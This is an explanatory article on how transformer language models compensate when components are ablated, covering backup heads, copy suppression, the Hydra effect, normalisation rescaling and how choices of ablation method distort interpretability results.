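Three attention heads in GPT-2 Small write the answer to one kind of sentence-completion task almost directly into the output, yet removing all three hardly changes the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Interpretability in the Wild* while tracing how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They measured the score (logit) of the right name, "Mary", minus that of the wrong name, "John". Over many such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

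The three heads, called name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise its score. They have the largest direct effects of any heads in favour of the right name. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads now supplied the name. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured "John". Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it happens within a single run of the model, without any training. Anyone who judged the name movers by ablation alone would conclude that they contribute almost nothing.

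### A head that works against the answer

Part of the compensation comes from heads that lower the score of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the strongest of these, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), in *Copy Suppression*. If earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour a second "love", and suppressing it helps the model predict "war".

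In the sentence about the shop, the name movers raise the score for "Mary", and head 10.7 responds by lowering it. If the name movers add 2.0 and head 10.7 subtracts 1.4, removing the name movers lowers the score by only 0.6, because head 10.7 then stops subtracting.

McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution rose. Head 10.7 and a similar head in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the total rise. The backup heads responded through a different mechanism, so suppression explains only part of the self-repair even in this one task.

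In the example, the name movers write 2.0 into the output, but removing them lowers the final score by only 0.6. Ablation understates what a component writes, though it correctly measures what the model loses without it.

### Removing a whole attention layer

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements. They compared the change in the top token's score with the layer's direct effect.

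For most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would predict, even though later layers also lost an input. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more after attention layer 18 was removed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

To measure it, they added up the changes in the direct effects of everything after the removed attention layer $m$:

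$$\mathrm{CE}_m = \sum_{l>m}\Delta \mathrm{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l\ge m}\Delta \mathrm{DE}(f^l)$$

Here $a^l$ and $f^l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer $l$. The second sum includes layer $m$ because its feed-forward block comes after its attention block. If the removed layer had contributed 1.0 and later blocks together contribute 0.7 more than before, the compensatory effect is 0.7 and the score falls by 0.3.

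At layer 23, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. Where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of the compensation came from other attention layers contributing more, and the rest came from feed-forward blocks that lowered the top token's score less than they had before the ablation. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward blocks.

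Early layers showed the opposite pattern. They had almost no direct effect, but removing them had a large effect because later layers build on their output. A small direct effect, like a small ablation effect, is therefore not reliable evidence that a component is unimportant.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair, since it trains a network to work when values are missing. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components and so favors robustness, but they didn't test this.

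They also give a simple example of how removing a component can have no effect for two very different reasons. Suppose the component outputs $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$, giving $x + f$.

- With erasure, $f = -x$. The result is 0 whether or not the first component works.
- With replacement, $f = 0$ when $x = u$, and $f = u$ when $x$ is missing. The result is always $u$.

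Deleting a component can leave the model's result unchanged for two reasons. The component's output may never reach the result, or it may normally supply the whole result but be replaced by a later component after the deletion. Comparing what the later component does before and after the deletion shows which explanation is correct.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models on general text, mostly from the Pile. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

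$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

for the score of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the score even rose when a helpful head was removed. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all these results.

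One mechanism requires no other head or neuron at all. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream shorter, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

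Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The score therefore falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, because the divisor changed by 2%.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, across many layers. They treat the figure as rough, and it may be too high because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which raises negative values to zero.

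Feed-forward neurons also contribute to self-repair, in the way McGrath and colleagues described for whole blocks. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensated most differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The effects of many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the few strongest neurons don't fully account for the repair.

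Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers refine a shared running guess, so a later head can do work that an earlier one left undone. Consistent with this, some backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. However, the researchers' informal impression was that self-repair doesn't occur for induction heads.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this apparent repair is a fixed relationship that already exists in the intact model. A single deletion can't show this because it gives only two points, before and after, so they varied the strength of a signal in steps.

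Their task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the fact claimed, and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly influence the answer. If a core neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

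$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

The dose $\lambda$ is how much of the signal remains. At 1 the neuron is unchanged. At 0 its value is halfway between those for the two statements, so it carries no information about which one was given. At −1 it has the value for the opposite statement, so the signal is fully reversed.

Reversing the core lowered the combined margin of the right answers over the wrong ones by 52.7% to 56.6%. In Llama-3-8B, the margin fell from 7.78 to 3.67. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the core carrying about half of the total effect, which is easy to misread because reversing a core that decided every answer alone would lower the margin by 200%, from 7.78 to −7.78. If the effects simply add up, the core's signal accounts for about a quarter of the margin.

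They then measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the right answer at each dose. These parts, which they call directions, are mostly single neurons, plus some components of attention heads. The contribution of direction $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. For a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, the fitted values are −0.195 and −0.653:

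| Dose | Signal in the core | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | Halved | −0.52 |
| 0 | None | −0.20 |
| −0.5 | Half strength, reversed | +0.13 |
| −1 | Fully reversed | +0.46 |

The neuron pushes against the core at every dose. While the core favours the right answer, this does harm. Once the core favours the wrong answer strongly enough, the same opposition helps. Nothing switches on. Removing the signal without reversing it raises the neuron's contribution from −0.85 to −0.20, and an ordinary ablation would record that rise of 0.65 as self-repair. (The line is only approximate. The measured averages at the two ends were about −1.07 and +0.54.)

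Of the 81 directions Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, as in this example, and positive for 16, which means those 16 passed on the core's signal. These proportions don't describe the whole model, because the researchers chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range. A slightly curved line predicted these points better, so the straight line is a good approximation but not exact. The responses levelled off beyond full reversal.

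Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because deletion usually shortens the residual stream, whereas replacing one value with its opposite doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say that the 4.5% bound doesn't apply to deletion.

They also returned to the names task in GPT-2 Small and varied the signal from two of the name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127.

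This fits what McDougall and colleagues found about head 10.7, but it is less conclusive for the backup heads. For example, a head with a constant of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.1 once the signal is gone. Its response would follow the line perfectly, yet most people would call it a backup that starts working when needed. A negative slope alone therefore doesn't show that a head opposed the answer before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that become active only under ablation.

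The evidence is also limited to the names task and one true/false task, which was tested at only one position in the text. The model never has to write more than one word. It is unknown whether the same account explains compensation in longer answers.

### What the replacement value does

The dose account also shows why zero, mean and resample ablation can disagree about the same component. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones:

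| Replacement | New value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from a true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from a false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

On a true statement, zero ablation makes this neuron indicate falsehood more strongly than any false statement does, instead of removing its signal. It also doubles the correct signal on false statements, so an experimenter who tested only those might conclude that the neuron was harmful.

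Mean ablation removes the signal here only because both statements are typical. If a pair has values of 5.0 and 4.6, replacing the 5.0 with 4 gives a dose of −4. Such a dose can still be a small absolute change, because the dose is measured relative to the small gap between the two values. In the names task, mean ablation of the name movers gave a dose near 0 on average, but for one of them the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of sentence pairs.

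Resampling from the same task leaves the signal intact about half the time and reverses it the other half. The signal therefore averages close to 0, though it is close to 0 in hardly any single run. This is one reason resample ablation needs many samples.

The value that replaces a head's output also affects the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation's divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed while ablating.

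### Finding the least harmful constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a combination of values that never occurred in training. The measured damage includes both, but only deletion reflects the component's own contribution.

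The proposed remedy is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ always outputs $a$. The loss therefore measures how far the predictions move, whether or not they were correct. The researchers can't compute $a^*$ from a formula, so they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

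The optimal constant does the least average damage of any replacement that ignores the input. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do less damage. Resampling uses a random value each time, and its average damage can't be lower than that of the best single value. Since the optimal constant also carries no information about the input, any extra damage from these methods must come from the choice of replacement.

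The extra damage can be large. The researchers ablated GPT-2 Small's attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time on the names task. They compared the results with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, so most of the context stays consistent.

| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Agreement with counterfactual ablation on the ranking |
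|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, and mean ablation about three times as much. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently. (The last column gives rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.)

Optimal ablation also changed the results of circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a model that can do a task while everything else is ablated. When the search kept 1,000 connections between components for the names task, optimal ablation allowed circuits with 62% less damage than mean ablation and 88% less than resample ablation. It also made the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand look much better. An automatic search found circuits no larger than theirs with about 85%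 less damage under the other methods, but only 29% less under optimal ablation.

Using an optimised constant instead of noise also made it clearer where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. In the standard test, researchers add noise to the name of a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, restore the original output of a few layers, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Restoring five late attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% with noise, but 42.6% with the constant. For a group of middle layers that seem to matter little, the average recovery fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

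Optimal ablation doesn't prevent self-repair, though, because later heads can still compensate for the missing component and rescaling can still occur. A poor replacement makes a component look more important than it is, while self-repair makes it look less important, so the two errors can partly cancel. Correcting only the replacement error may therefore leave a larger underestimate of what the component writes. Optimal ablation also fits its constant to one task, so a component that looks dispensable on that task may matter on others.

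### Necessity, sufficiency and meaning

An ablation tests only whether a model needs a component for particular inputs, with a particular replacement value and the rest of the model in place. If performance collapses, a different replacement value might have preserved it. Unchanged performance may mean that the component is unused or that another component compensated for its loss.

To test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, researchers keep it and ablate everything else. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads preserved 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference on the names task. They left the feed-forward blocks intact and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammatical structure but other names. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only in combination with the feed-forward blocks and the grammatical information in those averages.

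A sufficient circuit may also leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits that run side by side. Either is sufficient alone, so removing one has no effect, as with duplicate heads, but a complete explanation has to include both.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, performance should fall by similar amounts in both. It did when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes, such as the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and suppressing heads matched the intact model more closely than the full circuit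 did, even though it was clearly less complete. A circuit's good performance on its own is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

Different controls address different errors:

- Removing random components of the same kind, from the same layers, tests whether the damage is specific to the chosen ones.
- Comparing several replacement values shows whether the result depends on the replacement.
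- Measuring the direct effects of later components before and after the removal reveals compensation, and holding the normalisation fixed shows how much of it is rescaling.
- Removing components in groups can expose duplicates, as it did with layers and critical neurons.
- Testing on other kinds of text guards against mistaking a component's role in one task for its general function.

Head 10.7 shows why the last control matters. Removing the head makes predictions slightly worse on ordinary text but makes the model more confident in the right answer on the names task. The names task alone would therefore suggest that the head is a defect.

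Even a well-controlled ablation doesn't reveal what a component computes, so McDougall and colleagues had to test their explanation of head 10.7 separately. They kept only the head's attention to the earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' scores, replacing the rest with averages. This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on GPT-2 Small's predictions across ordinary web text. The result supports copy suppression as the head's main function, though it doesn't explain when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.
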